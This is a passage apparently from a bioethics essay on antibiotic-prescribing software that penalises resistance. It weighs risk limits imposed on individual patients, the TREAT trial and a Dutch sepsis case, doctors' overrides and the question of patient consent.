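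Some existing guidelines would fail this test. Millar discusses American advice that allowed doctors to treat pneumonia with one family of antibiotics alone until resistance in the main bacterium reached 25%. Critics estimated that this could cause about one avoidable death per hundred patients, a hundred times the limit for an imposed risk. They proposed switching drugs when the cost of those deaths exceeded the savings from the cheaper drug. Millar objects to that too, because it weighs many small savings against a life.

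The Dutch sepsis case is much closer. If keeping the usual treatment causes one extra death per 1,700 patients, the risk is about six in 10,000, which is too high to impose on patients without their consent but acceptable with it. The software's estimate would also have to be very accurate. Even the TREAT trial, with 2,326 patients, was much too small to detect a difference of six deaths per 10,000.

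A limit on deaths also doesn't protect patients from other grave harms, such as permanent kidney damage, unless the designer adds limits for those. And the limit protects the patient no matter how many other people die as a result. If each carbapenem course had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone else, treating 1,700 Dutch patients with carbapenems would save one of them and kill nearly two other people, but the limit for imposed risks would still require carbapenems.

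### Disclosure, consent and overrides

The software could show the doctor which drug it would recommend without the penalty, what the patient loses by taking the drug it recommends instead, and how much harm to others the penalty represents. For the patient with a bloodstream infection, it would show that the narrow-spectrum drug adds 1.2 deaths per hundred patients. A doctor who saw that figure would very probably override the recommendation and might report the mistaken penalty.

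Overrides could also cancel charges that are correct. Modlin notes that doctors tolerate very little avoidable harm to their own patients, and that resistance is among their least important considerations when prescribing. Lambregts and colleagues think it untenable to expect doctors to balance harm to the patient against resistance during a consultation, and want guideline committees to do it. Individual exceptions were common in Oregon, where private health plans covered 87% of Medicaid patients for a fixed payment and often paid for treatments below the funding line. Bodenheimer describes one plan that approved an unproven $75,000 cancer treatment below the line for a nine-year-old.

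Telling the patient creates another problem. If she can refuse the narrow drug, she will often have good reason to, because she bears all of the extra risk. TREAT's designers found no solution to this, and concluded that future patients' right to less harm outweighs the present patient's right to share in the decision. They were discussing moderate to severe infections, so this could mean giving a seriously ill person a less effective drug without asking her.

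People could instead consent to the policy before they fall ill. Millar points out that someone who accepts a small risk from an antibiotic restriction today may need a working antibiotic later, so the restriction can benefit the people it burdens. Lambregts and colleagues tested their method for setting antibiotic policy in groups that included doctors, a patient and a healthy member of the public. A few representatives cannot consent for everyone, and the trade-off is worse for a 90-year-old patient, who faces the risk now and may not live to benefit. The hospital can at least publish the risk it has decided to impose, as Millar recommends for antibiotic guidelines, so that patients can challenge it.
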